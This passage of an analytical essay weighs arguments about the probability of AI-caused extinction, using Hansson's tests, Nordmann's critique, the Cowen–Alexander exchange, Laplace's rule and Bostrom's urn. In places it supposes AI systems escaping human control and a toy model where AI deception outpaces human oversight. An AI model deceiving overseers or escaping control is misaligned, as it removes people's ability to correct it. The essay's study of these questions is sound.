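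Zoellner's optimism partly supports Herd. He put the chance of doom below 1% if AGI arrives after 2040, because he assumed that people would learn to control AI if they had another decade with systems close to human level. He gave no evidence for this assumption, so it doesn't meet his own standard for a good argument.

If the arguments on both sides are poor, people should keep the probability they started with. Someone who began at 13% should stay there rather than move to 50%. One reply to Zoellner asked him to imagine arguing with someone who began at 50%. He would then have to give reasons for his own starting point, and such reasons are hard to put into arguments. One way to justify starting at 50% is the principle that we should treat outcomes as equally likely when we know nothing that favours any of them.

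The result of applying that principle depends on how we divide up the outcomes, even if nothing about AI changes. With two outcomes, doom and survival, doom gets a probability of one half. But in the same thread Vladimir Nesov complained that "doom" was ambiguous between extinction and the loss of most of the wealth humanity could one day gain from the universe. With three outcomes, extinction, survival without most of that wealth, and survival with it, each gets one third. Existential catastrophe, which covers the first two, then has a probability of 67%. The principle is also implausible as a general policy. If each of ten unprecedented technologies had an independent 50% chance of ending humanity, our chance of surviving all ten would be 1 in 1,024.

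A similar dispute arose over when superhuman AI will arrive. *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* holds that reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1% chance of it within five years. In January 2026 a commenter called fergusq objected that a reasonable starting point is that it won't arrive soon, since any given decade has only a very small chance of being the one when it does. But that chance depends on how many decades we count. If we spread the probability evenly over the next thousand years, each five-year period gets 0.5%, and over the next hundred, each gets 5%. Neither calculation takes into account what we know about the current state of AI research.

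Starting from the consensus avoids these puzzles, but the Manifold figure is a poor measure of it. A commenter called rotatingpaguro noted that a bet on extinction can never pay out, because nobody would be left to collect, so people who want to win should always bet against it. Another commenter, Amalthea, complained that the question can only resolve one way. Zoellner replied that most users probably answer honestly because no real money is involved, and that other markets and surveys give similar figures. Amalthea answered that without real money, a market loses the advantages it is supposed to have over a survey, and that the agreement between sources shows only that they are highly correlated. The 13% is therefore best read as a poll of Manifold's users, which is some evidence but doesn't place the burden of proof entirely on people who disagree with it.

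Amalthea accepted little more than the weak argument and still put the probability of doom, if strong AI is built, anywhere from 10% to 90%. The weak argument cannot produce that range by itself. One bit of evidence raises a probability of 1% to 2%, 13% to 23%, and 50% to 67%, so people who agree on how strong the argument is can still reach very different probabilities if they start from different ones. Moving from 13% to 50% takes a likelihood ratio of 6.7, or about 2.7 bits, which is nearly three times what Zoellner allows for all the weak arguments together.

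Estimates can also change a good deal without much new evidence. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* gives 42.22% based on the forecaster's own reasoning and 17.42% all things considered. He had raised the second figure mainly because he had decided to discount his own reasoning less heavily. Anyone defending 13%, 50% or any other starting point has to say which past cases AI resembles and how they turned out. The weak argument is only that AI is new and powerful, so it can't settle which starting point is right.

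## Nanotechnology and Sven Ove Hansson's tests for arguments from possibility

Around 2000, people argued about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and devices on the scale of atoms and molecules, much as they now argue about AI. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined tiny machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. He warned that if such machines escaped and fed on whatever they found, they might multiply until they had consumed all life on Earth, an outcome that became known as "grey goo". Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought this fear to a much wider audience in 2000 with his essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* magazine. He proposed giving up the most dangerous lines of research.

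Nanotechnology enthusiasts promised abundance, and the hopes Hansson lists include cheap solar energy, devices in the bloodstream that attack cancer cells, artificial organs, and the revival of people whose bodies had been frozen. As Hansson noted, people described the devices they hoped for or feared by function rather than composition, and no one knew whether engineers could ever make them. The nanotechnology that did exist consisted mostly of new materials, whose problems, according to *Living with Uncertainty*, had to do with toxicity.

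The fear of grey goo faded, partly because Drexler narrowed his warning. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued in "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" that molecular manufacturing does not need free-roaming machines that copy themselves, because a factory that cannot move about or feed on natural materials could do the same work. They thought someone might still build a runaway replicator on purpose, but only with great difficulty and for little gain, and they were more concerned about new weapons. The chemist Richard Smalley had argued in 2001 that Drexler's machines could not work at all. Neither the replicators nor the factories have been built, so events have not tested the original warning. Drexler could revise it because he had described a mechanism and could see that designers could leave out the dangerous parts. The short argument about AI cannot be revised in this way because it does not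 describe a mechanism.

### Hopes and fears of the same form

Risk analysts had developed their methods for well-defined dangers from well-known technologies, such as a bomb that explodes by accident. Hansson thought these methods were little use for devices that might never exist, so he examined the arguments themselves. An argument from mere possibility has a negative form:

1. A can lead to B.
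2. We should not bring about B.
3. So we should not do A.

In the positive form, A could lead to B, B is something we should bring about, and so we should do A. Applied to AI, arguments from possibility imply both that we should stop developing it because it could lead to human extinction and that we should continue because it could lead to a cure for every cancer. These conclusions cannot both be right, so an argument of this form is not enough to establish either. Hansson observed that each side in the nanotechnology dispute saw clearly how uncertain the other's predictions were but played down the uncertainty of its own.

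Anyone can produce an unlimited number of arguments from possibility. Effects are so unpredictable that almost any action, or failure to act, could start a social conflict that ends in war. The possibilities that people happen to discuss are therefore a small selection. Hansson warns against considering only possibilities that somebody has already put forward, and against picking out those that support a view we already hold.

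Some bare possibilities still matter, as Hansson's example of the pistol shows. He contrasts the warning about the pistol with a demand to stop research on tiny devices that carry drugs to the right organ, on the grounds that the devices might prove toxic after years of use. This demand is much less persuasive, because the devices might also cure diseases better than existing treatments do.

### The nano divide

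Hansson offers two tests for separating the possibilities that matter to a decision from those that don't. Under one of them, the test of alternative causes, an argument that a technology could cause some harm fails if an equally serious harm is at least as plausible without the technology. Hansson's example is the "nano divide", a growing inequality between people who have access to nanotechnology and people who do not. The world already has such divides in sanitation, food and medicine. Hansson expected any useful new technology to produce another, including any that was funded instead of nanotechnology.

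The test also rules out some arguments in favour of nanotechnology, such as the hope some people had that it might provide a cheap way to desalinate seawater. Nobody knew whether the solution would come from nanotechnology, biotechnology or anything at all, so Hansson thought this hope might support research in general but not nanotechnology in particular.

The short argument about AI fails this test. It describes AI only as a new and powerful technology, so we could replace "AI" with "synthetic biology" or "climate engineering" without changing another word. A defender might fairly reply that dangers add up. If engineered diseases and AI could each destroy us, giving up AI would still remove one of the two dangers, whereas giving up nanotechnology would only have moved the divide elsewhere. We therefore should not use the test to dismiss every danger for which another technology poses a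 similar one. But this reply works only if AI would add more danger than it removed. AI's novelty and power cannot show that it would, because a powerful technology might also protect us from engineered diseases.

The argument passes only if it rests on something special to AI. Ngo's strong version, the second species argument, passes because no virus or power station threatens to replace humans as the most intelligent species on the planet. The argument from powerful black boxes is weaker here, since people have used other technologies without understanding them. Passing the test shows only that a fear is specific to the technology, not that it is likely to come true. Grey goo also passes, since ordinary factories do not escape and multiply, but Drexler came to think it an unlikely accident.

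### Insect-sized robots

The test of alternative effects is whether the same technology could have an opposite effect that is at least as plausible and important. For example, brain implants built with nanotechnology might let one person control another's behaviour, but they might also restore movement and sensation to disabled people.

Hansson's longer example is the fear that armies will attack with flying robots the size of insects. He replies that states could equally use the robots to gather intelligence, and that war might become less likely if governments knew more about each other. A critic can answer that terrorists could use the robots too, and an advocate can reply that the robots would make it harder for terrorists to hide. Hansson leaves the dispute open. He admits that the link between good intelligence and peace is controversial, but so is the original assumption that better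 weapons make wars more likely or more destructive. He values the test because it makes both sides examine their assumptions.

Two details of the test matter for AI. The test requires only that we cannot tell whether the feared effect or its opposite is more plausible, not that the two are exactly equally probable. And if the two effects matter equally, the argument against the technology fails, but that doesn't give us an argument for it.

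With AI, the opposite effect is a catastrophe that AI prevents. For example, an AI system might design a vaccine that stops an engineered disease that would otherwise kill everyone. Zoellner made this kind of reply to long lists of disasters, and it works even better against the short argument. A powerful technology can protect as well as destroy, and preventing extinction is as large an effect as causing it. As long as we know only that AI is new and powerful, the two possibilities cancel out.

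### Whether irreversibility breaks the tie

A defender can answer that extinction is permanent, whereas people who decide to wait can change their minds. This is a good answer if the benefits of AI are ordinary, since a society that waits 20 years for better medicines and cheaper goods still gets them, although too late for some of its members. The answer is weaker if AI might prevent extinction, because a society that dies of a disease AI would have stopped cannot reverse its decision to wait.

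Breaking the tie requires more information. Suppose that each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal catastrophe that AI would have prevented. Waiting ten years then adds about 0.1 percentage points of risk. If people learn enough in those ten years to reduce the chance that AI itself destroys us from 5% to 4%, waiting is well worth it. If the yearly chance is 1 in 500 instead, waiting adds about two percentage points of risk and removes only one. These figures are invented, but any case for waiting needs some idea of how dangerous the world is without AI and how much people would learn about controlling AI in the meantime.

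Treating both sides alike can still lead to caution. Tomasik, in *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, criticises decision rules that place a heavy burden of proof on one side only, and prefers to weigh the expected harms and benefits of each option. He concludes that novel and transformative technologies justify a high degree of caution. Unlike an argument from bare possibility, this approach requires a rough estimate of how likely the harms are.

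### The five steps and the marks of seriousness

In 2011 Hansson made the two tests part of a longer procedure:

1. Search for arguments from possibility that point in different directions.
2. Use science to make them more specific or to refute them.
3. Apply the two tests.
4. Judge how serious the remaining possibilities are.
5. Look for a course of action that will be defensible in retrospect.

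For AI, the search in the first step would turn up many possibilities, including extinction, the prevention of extinction, a dictatorship that nobody can overthrow and the end of many diseases. The short argument helps least with the second step, because scientists cannot test the claim that something new might be dangerous. They can test more definite claims. Hansson's example in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* is the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism. Researchers found autism no more common in vaccinated people than in unvaccinated ones, and nobody has found a plausible mechanism. It remains a bare possibility that the vaccine causes autism, but it is equally possible that merry-go-rounds do, or that the vaccine protects against it.

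Sometimes heeding a warning would prevent the research that could refute it. In 1969 a letter in *Nature* warned that polywater, a supposed new form of water, might convert all the ordinary water on Earth and destroy life. Scientists soon showed that polywater did not exist. Hansson (2005) points out in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* that if they had heeded the warning, nobody would have tried to repeat the original experiments, and we might still not know that polywater wasn't real. People who study dangerous AI have a similar difficulty because the best way to learn how a very capable system behaves is to build one, although they can at least begin with weaker systems.

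The fourth step matters most for the short argument because it allows for dangers that nobody has thought of yet. Hansson imagines a genetically altered earthworm that aerates the soil better and would eventually replace the common one. Even if scientists had answered every specific worry about erosion and disease, he thinks it would not be irrational to reject the new worm for fear of unforeseen harms. But it would be irrational to reject a second bridge between Sweden and Denmark because it might somehow lead to nuclear war, since not building it might lead to nuclear war just as easily.

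Hansson explains the difference by an asymmetry of uncertainty: releasing the worm makes the future much harder to foresee than not releasing it, and the bridge does not. He considers such an asymmetry necessary before we take unknown dangers seriously, but not sufficient. We should also look for three marks of seriousness:

- **Novelty.** Unknown dangers come mainly from new and untested phenomena. A new chemical in the stratosphere is one, and another bridge is not.
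- **No limit in space or time.** If we know that the effects will stay in one place or end after a while, unknown dangers are less urgent.
- **Interference with complex systems in balance.** Changing an ecosystem is an example.

AGI would have all three features to a high degree. No one has experience of it. Software can spread around the world in minutes, and extinction is permanent. AGI could also affect economies, elections and armies at the same time, and people don't understand any of these well enough to predict how they would respond. A spam filter would have little of any of the three features, so the result depends on which AI we mean. For AGI, Hansson's method gives us a reason to investigate, even though the short argument failed both of his tests.

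Hansson accepts the refusal, which is in some tension with his test of alternative effects. We could invent a wonderful unforeseen effect of the earthworm to match every terrible one, and by that test they should cancel. One way to reconcile the refusal with the test is that healthy soil already works, so a large random change is more likely to damage it than improve it. Whether the same holds for AI depends on how safe humanity is now. If we are fairly secure, we have more to lose than gain from an unpredictable change, but the comparison with healthy soil fails if we are already in serious danger from war or disease.

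The case for taking unforeseen dangers seriously rests on real events as well as imaginary worms. Hansson (2016), in *Evaluating the Uncertainties*, cites an influential 1975 report on nuclear reactors, which predicted one damaged or melted core in every 20,000 years of reactor operation. After about 15,000 such years there had been ten, or one in every 1,500, roughly 13 times the predicted rate. Engineers who list the ways a reactor can fail never find them all, and critics of the short argument should not assume that AI has only the dangers people can describe today. But nuclear engineers could learn from operating reactors how far off their estimate was. Grey goo also had all three marks, so we can use a high score to decide where to look, but not to predict what we will find.

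### Judging a decision from the future

For the last step, we imagine looking back on our decision from each of several possible futures. Hansson (2007), in *Hypothetical Retrospection*, explains that we should judge it by the values we hold now and by what we knew when we made it. The owner of a factory who installs a fire alarm in a temporary building can defend the expense even if there is never a fire. If there is one, he may wish he had bought a sprinkler system, but he can still defend his decision if a fire was unlikely and the sprinklers would have made other important investments impossible. Hansson's rule of thumb is to find, for each option, the future in which it would be hardest to defend. We then choose an option that is acceptable in all of them. If no option is, we choose the one with the smallest worst failure:

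choose the option *a* for which the largest value of *f*(*a*, *v*) is smallest

Here *v* is a viewpoint in some possible future, and *f*(*a*, *v*) measures how morally wrong choosing *a* looks from that viewpoint. The rule resembles maximin, but it ranks options by how hard they are to defend rather than by how bad their outcomes are. So an unlikely disaster doesn't automatically decide the choice, because we may consider its probability when defending what we chose.

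Suppose we score three policies on AI from 0 (fully defensible) to 10 (indefensible). Building powerful systems without testing them gets a 9 if one of them then causes a disaster that people had warned about. A permanent ban gets an 8 if a plague comes that AI could have stopped, and the ban rested on a bare possibility. Building in stages, with tests and a readiness to stop, gets a 4 at worst, so it is the best choice. But that score is right only if tests would reveal the danger in time. Someone who thinks a dangerous system would pass every test until it was too late might give this policy a 9 as well, and would then prefer the ban. The procedure doesn't settle that disagreement, but it shifts the dispute from what is possible to how good the tests are.

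### Nordmann's "if" and "then"

Hansson's tests are for people who have already decided to discuss a remote possibility, but the philosopher Alfred Nordmann doubted that they should discuss it at all. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) describes a pattern among both enthusiasts and critics of human enhancement technologies. A writer starts with an "if" about a development that might never happen, follows it with a "then" about what needs attention now, and ends up treating the development as though it were on its way. For example, Nordmann accepts that if people could conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a kind of murder. He objects when writers drop the "if" and treat anyone who doubts today's research into ageing as an accomplice to murder.

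Nordmann's main practical complaint is that ethical concern is scarce. He wrote that while ethicists debated machines that might one day read thoughts, deep-brain stimulation was already using electrodes to change patients' moods. He contrasts such debates with the response to global warming, where the public and politicians first satisfied themselves that the trend was real, or at least highly plausible, and then looked for ways to slow it. Nobody had to assume a scientific breakthrough. Nordmann also distinguishes physical possibility from technical possibility, which requires that people can build the thing. Pointing out that no law of physics forbids superhuman machines shows only that such machines are physically possible.

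Nordmann also criticized an argument about AI. In 2006 Nick Bostrom wrote that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI makes a big assumption that could well prove false, so it is important to consider that people will build intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann accused him of treating two outcomes as equally likely merely because neither was certain, and of shifting the burden of proof to doubters. He compared this to creationists who demand absolute proof of evolution. The accusation is partly fair, since Bostrom did say that assuming AI to be impossible or thousands of years away was at least as unwarranted as the opposite assumption, and he gave no evidence for that in the passage Nordmann quotes. But Bostrom concluded only that the possibility deserved consideration, which requires much less than equal odds. Progress since 2007 has also made that possibility look considerably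 less remote.

Judging what would happen in an imagined future is also difficult because that future is itself only more or less plausible. Nordmann elsewhere calls this "plausibility squared". Someone who argues about what goals a superhuman AI would have must judge both how plausible such a system is and how plausible those goals would be if it existed. Suppose superhuman AI has a 50% chance of arriving this century and, if it arrives, a 20% chance of escaping human control. The chance of both is 10%, but a writer who forgets that the second figure is conditional will report 20%.

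### Waiting for the "if"

The obvious reply to Nordmann is that it may be too late to act on the "then" by the time we settle the "if". Brey (2017) grants that ethicists who study an entrenched technology can make better-informed judgements, because they have data about real products and their effects. But an entrenched technology is harder to change. David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is still easy to control, people know too little about its effects, and by the time they know the effects, control has become difficult and expensive.

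Whether waiting is safe depends on the timing. If a safeguard takes ten years to develop and the dangerous device would arrive four years after people were sure it was feasible, they need to start on the safeguard six years before they are sure. For other technologies, people can wait without much loss. Nordmann points out that ethicists dealt successfully with reproductive medicine by following close behind each new technique, and began a useful discussion of toxic nanoparticles once the particles existed. In both cases the early harms would have been small enough to learn from, so the reply is strongest for people who have reasons to expect AI to fail without such a warning.

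Some defenders of speculative ethics make the opposite mistake and accept possibilities too readily. Patrick Lin and Fritz Allhoff, whom Hansson quotes, recommend treating most technological possibilities as "reasonable until proven otherwise", because people once thought telephones, aeroplanes and personal computers impossible or impractical. Their examples are all inventions that arrived. A fair list would also include things that people expected but never got, such as polywater's destructive powers or, so far, Drexler's assemblers. Hansson warned against this kind of biased selection. The rule also admits nearly every possibility, so it doesn't help readers decide which ones deserve their limited attention.

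Nordmann's criticism fits AI less well now than it fitted nanotechnology in 2007, because capable AI systems already exist. People use them to write programs and carry out tasks on computers, and researchers can examine what they do. Nordmann also makes an exception for visions used to justify research that is already being funded, which he thinks we can question without deciding how plausible they are. AGI qualifies, since companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind openly aim to build it and spend billions of dollars trying. We can ask them why anyone should accept that aim, and what they would do if a system proved uncontrollable, without first agreeing on when AGI will arrive.

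His complaint about scarce attention has also lost some of its force. A researcher who finds out why an existing system ignores an instruction is working on a present fault, and may also learn something about more capable systems. A debate about how humans should divide the galaxy with superintelligent machines addresses no present fault and depends on several "ifs" at once. The existence of today's systems does not settle whether people will build superhuman ones or whether those would escape control. The first half of Bostrom's sentence no longer sounds like science fiction, but someone who infers catastrophe from AI's novelty and power still leaves out both "ifs".

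## Past technologies as evidence: Tyler Cowen against Scott Alexander

One way to judge the fear of AI is to look at how the many earlier technologies with unforeseeable effects turned out. The economist Tyler Cowen did this in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, a March 2023 post on his blog Marginal Revolution, and concluded that we should go ahead with AI. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, answered that Cowen had treated our ignorance of what AI will do as a reason to think it safe. Both accept the starting point of the short argument for catastrophe, which is that AI is a radical technology whose effects are hard to predict.

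### Cowen's case for taking the plunge

Cowen thinks nearly all living Americans have spent their lives in a bubble "outside of history", physically safe and without any truly radical technological change. He expects AI to end the second condition, and possibly wars to end the first. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody at the start of the printing press or of fossil fuels had much idea of the changes they would bring, and the same is true of fire.
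2. So nobody can foresee the long-term effects of AI.
3. So every specific scenario, including human extinction, is only a distant possibility.
4. The old stability is ending whether or not we develop AI, so we should at least get something in return.
5. So we should take the plunge.

He also argues that people who debate AI at length tend to become more pessimistic, whatever the truth is, because it is easier to describe how the world might be destroyed than how a changed world would work. Cowen recommends "radical agnosticism" instead of answering their arguments one by one. He still supports, and has helped fund, work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend.

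The printing press shows what is missing between steps 2 and 3. By Cowen's account, it made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, and may have contributed to Europe's wars of religion. He would accept the press again "in a heartbeat". He can say so because he knows how it turned out, which people in 1450 did not. The example is reassuring because the effects were good on balance, and their unpredictability adds nothing to that reassurance. If Cowen means that unpredictable technologies usually turn out well, he is arguing from a track record, and the three successes he picked are a small part of it.

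Step 4 is better, because it compares AI with the alternatives we have. Cowen imagines a critic asking whether he would board a plane if he had no idea whether it could land. He replies that staying on the ground is not an option, since American dominance is already under strain and China might build AI if the United States waited. But this reply depends on several forecasts. He expects AI's good effects to considerably outweigh the bad, thinks AI could help with other existential risks, and rules out international cooperation. Someone who is radically agnostic about AI's effects has no basis for the first two. If Cowen may make such forecasts, so may pessimists, and he would have to answer their arguments after all.

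### The "safe uncertainty fallacy"

Alexander's reply, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, reduces Cowen's argument to the claim that because the situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. This is unfair to step 4, which Alexander hardly discusses, and to Cowen's remark that the bad disruptions will be large, but it accurately describes the move from step 2 to step 3.

Alexander looks for a better argument behind that move, and suggests Cowen might mean that extinction has about a 1% chance because it is only one of, say, a hundred possible outcomes. In reply, he imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders, they might be long dead, or they might kill everyone. Nobody would put the danger at 1% because killing everyone is one of a hundred possibilities, or lower it to 0.5% when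 somebody thinks of a hundred more. The possibilities are not equally likely, and people can divide any of them as finely as they like.

Or Cowen might mean that we should treat a danger as zero until someone proves it. Alexander answers with the early weeks of the coronavirus outbreak, when doctors said there was no evidence that the virus could spread between people. Nobody had studied the question, so there was no evidence that it couldn't spread either. He argues that we still need a best guess when proof is missing on both sides.

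Alexander's best guess was a 33% chance that AI would cause human extinction, but he does not explain in the post how he reached that figure. He also claims that if we are totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", we should give it a probability of 50%. This rule has the same weakness he has just found in Cowen's list, because its result depends on how we divide up the outcomes. That does not undermine his more modest point that anyone who estimates the risk, even as a "distant possibility", needs reasons beyond uncertainty.

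Alexander has since given reasons. In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten in June 2026, he estimates a 20% chance that the first AIs powerful enough to eliminate humanity without being stopped will want to do so, given companies' current efforts. If they don't want to, he sees a 30% chance that humanity permanently loses much of its potential in some other way. If AI becomes that powerful, the combined chance is therefore 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 44%. His reasons concern how developers train AI systems and whether AI could help solve alignment before it becomes dangerous. Readers can dispute these reasons one at a time, which they couldn't do with the 33%.

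In September 2026 the AI entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan used aliens to make the opposite point. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, he told Mounk that he would rank extinction by AI with the possibility that aliens land tomorrow, which nobody worries about because it seems so unlikely. In Alexander's comparison, however, astronomers can already see the alien ship. Kaplan has suggested that something like AGI may already exist, so Alexander's comparison fits better even on Kaplan's view, though it leaves open whether the aliens are hostile.

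Unpredictability by itself supports neither side. Suppose people failed to foresee the main effects of nine in ten technologies that turned out well, and of nine in ten that turned out badly. Learning that AI's effects are unpredictable would then leave the odds of a good outcome unchanged. Anyone who infers danger or safety from unpredictability is relying on something else, such as a view about how technologies usually turn out.

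### The demand for a model

Cowen was more specific in May 2023 on EconTalk, the economist Russ Roberts's podcast, where he invited people worried about AI to publish models of how it would end the world and "join the discourse of science". According to the forum post *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, which quotes him, he had asked many well-informed people whether anyone had made such a model. Researchers had produced many models of COVID and climate change, which others could examine and test against data, but after some 20 years of discussion about AGI, he said, "there isn't a single model done".

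One reader replied that ten million years ago, nobody could have built a model, tested against data, of the danger that the descendants of chimpanzees would one day pose to the descendants of ground sloths. The two groups lived on different continents, a sloth could have crushed a chimpanzee, and there was no trend to extrapolate. A forecaster would have needed a speculative story in which the chimpanzees' descendants invented weapons. So a real danger may be impossible to model in advance. But many dangers that never materialised were also impossible to model, so the lack of a model is no reason to believe a story.

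Another reader proposed modelling one link in the argument, the idea that AI might rapidly improve itself, and offered $300 for a good attempt. He compared two feedback loops. In the computer game *Factorio*, players use ore from mining machines to build more mining machines, so the number of machines grows exponentially until the ore runs out. A compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, can also improve itself, but the gains soon become very small. If each round of improvement makes a system 10% better, it is about 117 times as good after 50 rounds. If the gain instead halves each round, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the system never becomes more than about 21% better than it was at the start. Researchers can measure which pattern AI development resembles. The reader added that a model needs more work if it implies that a self-improving AI should have destroyed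 humanity in 1982.

A third reader built a small model of the whole process, in which alignment at first improves and then collapses once AI systems become better at deceiving people than people are at overseeing them. The reader sent it to Cowen and reported that both of them thought it interesting but no real evidence. That seems right, because nobody has measured the point at which deception overtakes oversight, whereas epidemic models are informative because researchers have measured how the disease spreads. Writing down the assumptions at least helps researchers see what to measure. Cowen's own forecast that AI's benefits will outweigh its harms would also be better for having a model like this, but he has not offered one.

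Cowen proposes a different test in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026). He advises people who fear AI to spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on puts, contracts that pay off if share prices fall sharply. He is answering the writer Tom Chivers, who expects AI to boost the economy enormously but sees some risk that it kills everyone. Betting against the market would lose money in the first case and be useless in the second. Cowen replies that in most bad scenarios something terrible would happen early enough for investors to collect. Since few people who fear AI buy puts, he suspects that deep down they don't expect things to go so badly.

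In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, the journalist Matthew Yglesias (2026) pointed out that people worried about AI safety had mostly given him optimistic investment advice, such as to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and that it had paid off. We would expect such advice from people who think AI will become very powerful before it becomes deadly. Cowen's test could show only how sincerely people hold their fears, because their buying put options would not change how dangerous AI is.

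### A hundred inventions and no extinctions

Alexander mentions a stronger reassurance than Cowen's, although he rejects it. People have made perhaps a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture, and none of them has killed humanity. This is real evidence, since such a record is more likely if inventions are rarely deadly. A rule devised by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives one estimate of how much it should reassure us:

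chance that the next case is a failure = (failures + 1)/(cases + 2)

If 100 inventions have caused no extinctions, the rule gives a 1/102 chance, or about 1%, that the next one will. If 1,000 have caused none, the chance is 1/1,002, or about 0.1%. The rule never gives zero, unlike simply dividing past extinctions by past inventions.

The additions of 1 and 2 come from an assumption. Before looking at any cases, Laplace treats every failure rate *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If the rate is *p*, the chance that *n* inventions in a row are harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so high rates become less credible as harmless cases accumulate. Averaging over the rates that remain gives:

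∫ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 2)

Before the first case, the rule gives 50%, which would have been an absurd estimate of the danger from the first stone axe. Statisticians sometimes use a different starting assumption, which favours very low and very high rates. After 100 harmless inventions, it gives about 0.5% instead of 1%.

The rule also implies a large risk over many inventions. After *n* harmless inventions, it puts the chance that the next *m* are all harmless at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). After 100 harmless inventions, the chance that at least one of the next 100 causes extinction is 100/201, or about 50%. The chance is also about 50% for the next 1,000 inventions after 1,000 harmless ones. Anyone who cites the 1% as reassurance has to accept an even chance that humanity will not survive doubling its number of inventions, or explain why the rule doesn't apply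 there.

The larger difficulty is deciding what counts as a case. Electricity might be one technology or a thousand. The printing press could never have killed everyone, so its harmlessness tells us little about technologies that might. The rule gives very different answers for different choices:

| What we count | Cases | Extinctions | Chance for the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technologies that might be able to kill everyone, such as nuclear weapons and engineered diseases | 2 | 0 | 25% |
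| Major inventions | 100 | 0 | 1% |
| Inventions, counted more finely | 1,000 | 0 | 0.1% |
| More intelligent species replacing their predecessors | 12 | 12 | 93% |

In the last row, Alexander counts about a dozen occasions on which a more intelligent species succeeded an earlier one, as *Homo erectus* succeeded *Homo habilis*. He says the successor wiped out its predecessor each time. People on LessWrong call such exchanges "reference class tennis", because each side can answer any base rate with another.

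Alexander's class also has problems. No earlier species designed its successor or could test it first. Some of our predecessors evolved into later species instead of being killed off by them, and many people today carry Neanderthal genes. Still, his class reflects the fact that people are trying to build systems more intelligent than themselves, which a list of inventions leaves out. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by contrast, places AI with electricity and the internet. Someone who gives 90% weight to the class of major inventions and 10% to the class of successor species gets a risk of about 10%. With equal weights, the risk is 47%. The estimate depends almost entirely on the weights, and counting more inventions doesn't show which weights are right.

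We also don't yet know the full effects of past technologies. On his blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith observes that people can argue for unforeseen catastrophe from many technologies, and quotes the writer Gregory Benford's mock advice, "Never do anything for the first time." Nuclear weapons and synthetic biology might kill us, and Smith thinks it quite possible that universal literacy and lower child mortality have already condemned humanity to dwindle away. He means this as a reason not to be paralysed by fear, and it is a good one. But it also means that some technologies counted as harmless could still cause an extinction.

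### Whether survivors can trust the record

Another objection to counting past successes is that nobody would be left to record human extinction, so anyone who examines the record will find none, whether technology is safe or we have been extraordinarily lucky. In a 2010 paper, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect an "anthropic shadow" and argued that it leads people to underestimate the risk of catastrophes that would have prevented their existence.

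Suppose each major invention has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone in one world and a 5% chance in another. Humanity would survive 100 inventions with a probability of about 90% in the first world and about 0.6% in the second, so our survival favours the first by about 150 to 1. If the objection is right, however, we should consider only what survivors would see, which is a record without extinction in both worlds. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the record is not evidence for either world.

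The philosopher Teruji Thomas disputed this in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). He denies that the shadow produces a bias like ordinary survivorship bias, in which, for example, an investor judges fund managers only by the funds that still exist and leaves out failures that other people could have counted. We are not choosing our planet from a collection of survivors, and our evidence includes our own existence, which was much more likely in the safer world.

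An older example by the philosopher John Leslie illustrates the same point. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all of them miss. If they had hit him, he would not be alive to notice, but it would still be odd for him to conclude that his survival needs no explanation. He has good reason to think they missed on purpose. Similarly, we can treat our survival as evidence that past technologies were not very dangerous.

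The matter is less clear if the universe contains many civilisations, because some would survive even if technology were usually fatal. Philosophers disagree about whether we should reason as these particular people, who might well have died, or simply as some observers who survived. Survivors can also look for disasters that fell just short of extinction, since people would still be alive to observe them. If technologies often came close to killing everyone, we would expect history to contain several technological accidents that killed a tenth or a half of humanity, but it contains none. Even if Thomas is right, his argument only restores the estimates in the table, and we still have to decide which row to use.

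### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom reads the same record pessimistically in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from a large urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. We have drawn many white and grey balls but so far no black one. Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than care, because people cannot return a ball to the urn once they have seen its colour.

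Bostrom's main example is nuclear weapons. Making one requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that few groups other than governments could hope to do it. But nobody knew this until physicists worked out how such weapons function. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Anyone with a grudge could then have destroyed a city, and civilisation might not have lasted long. The example does more than raise the possibility of a black ball, because it describes how one would do its damage when many people have the means and a few have the motive.

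Critics object that the urn picture assumes there is a black ball, which is what it needs to show. An urn with none would have produced the same draws, and Bostrom's "easy" nuclear weapons are impossible in our world. He presents his claim as a hypothesis, so the objection doesn't refute it, but allowing for an urn with no black balls changes the estimated risk. Suppose it is equally likely that the urn has no black balls and that 1% of its balls are black. After 100 draws without a black ball, the chance that the urn contains any falls from 50% to about 27%, and the chance that the next ball is black is only 0.27%. Laplace's rule gave nearly four times as much because it spreads probability evenly over all failure rates, which leaves none for a rate of exactly zero. It therefore predicts a catastrophe sooner or later, provided people keep inventing.

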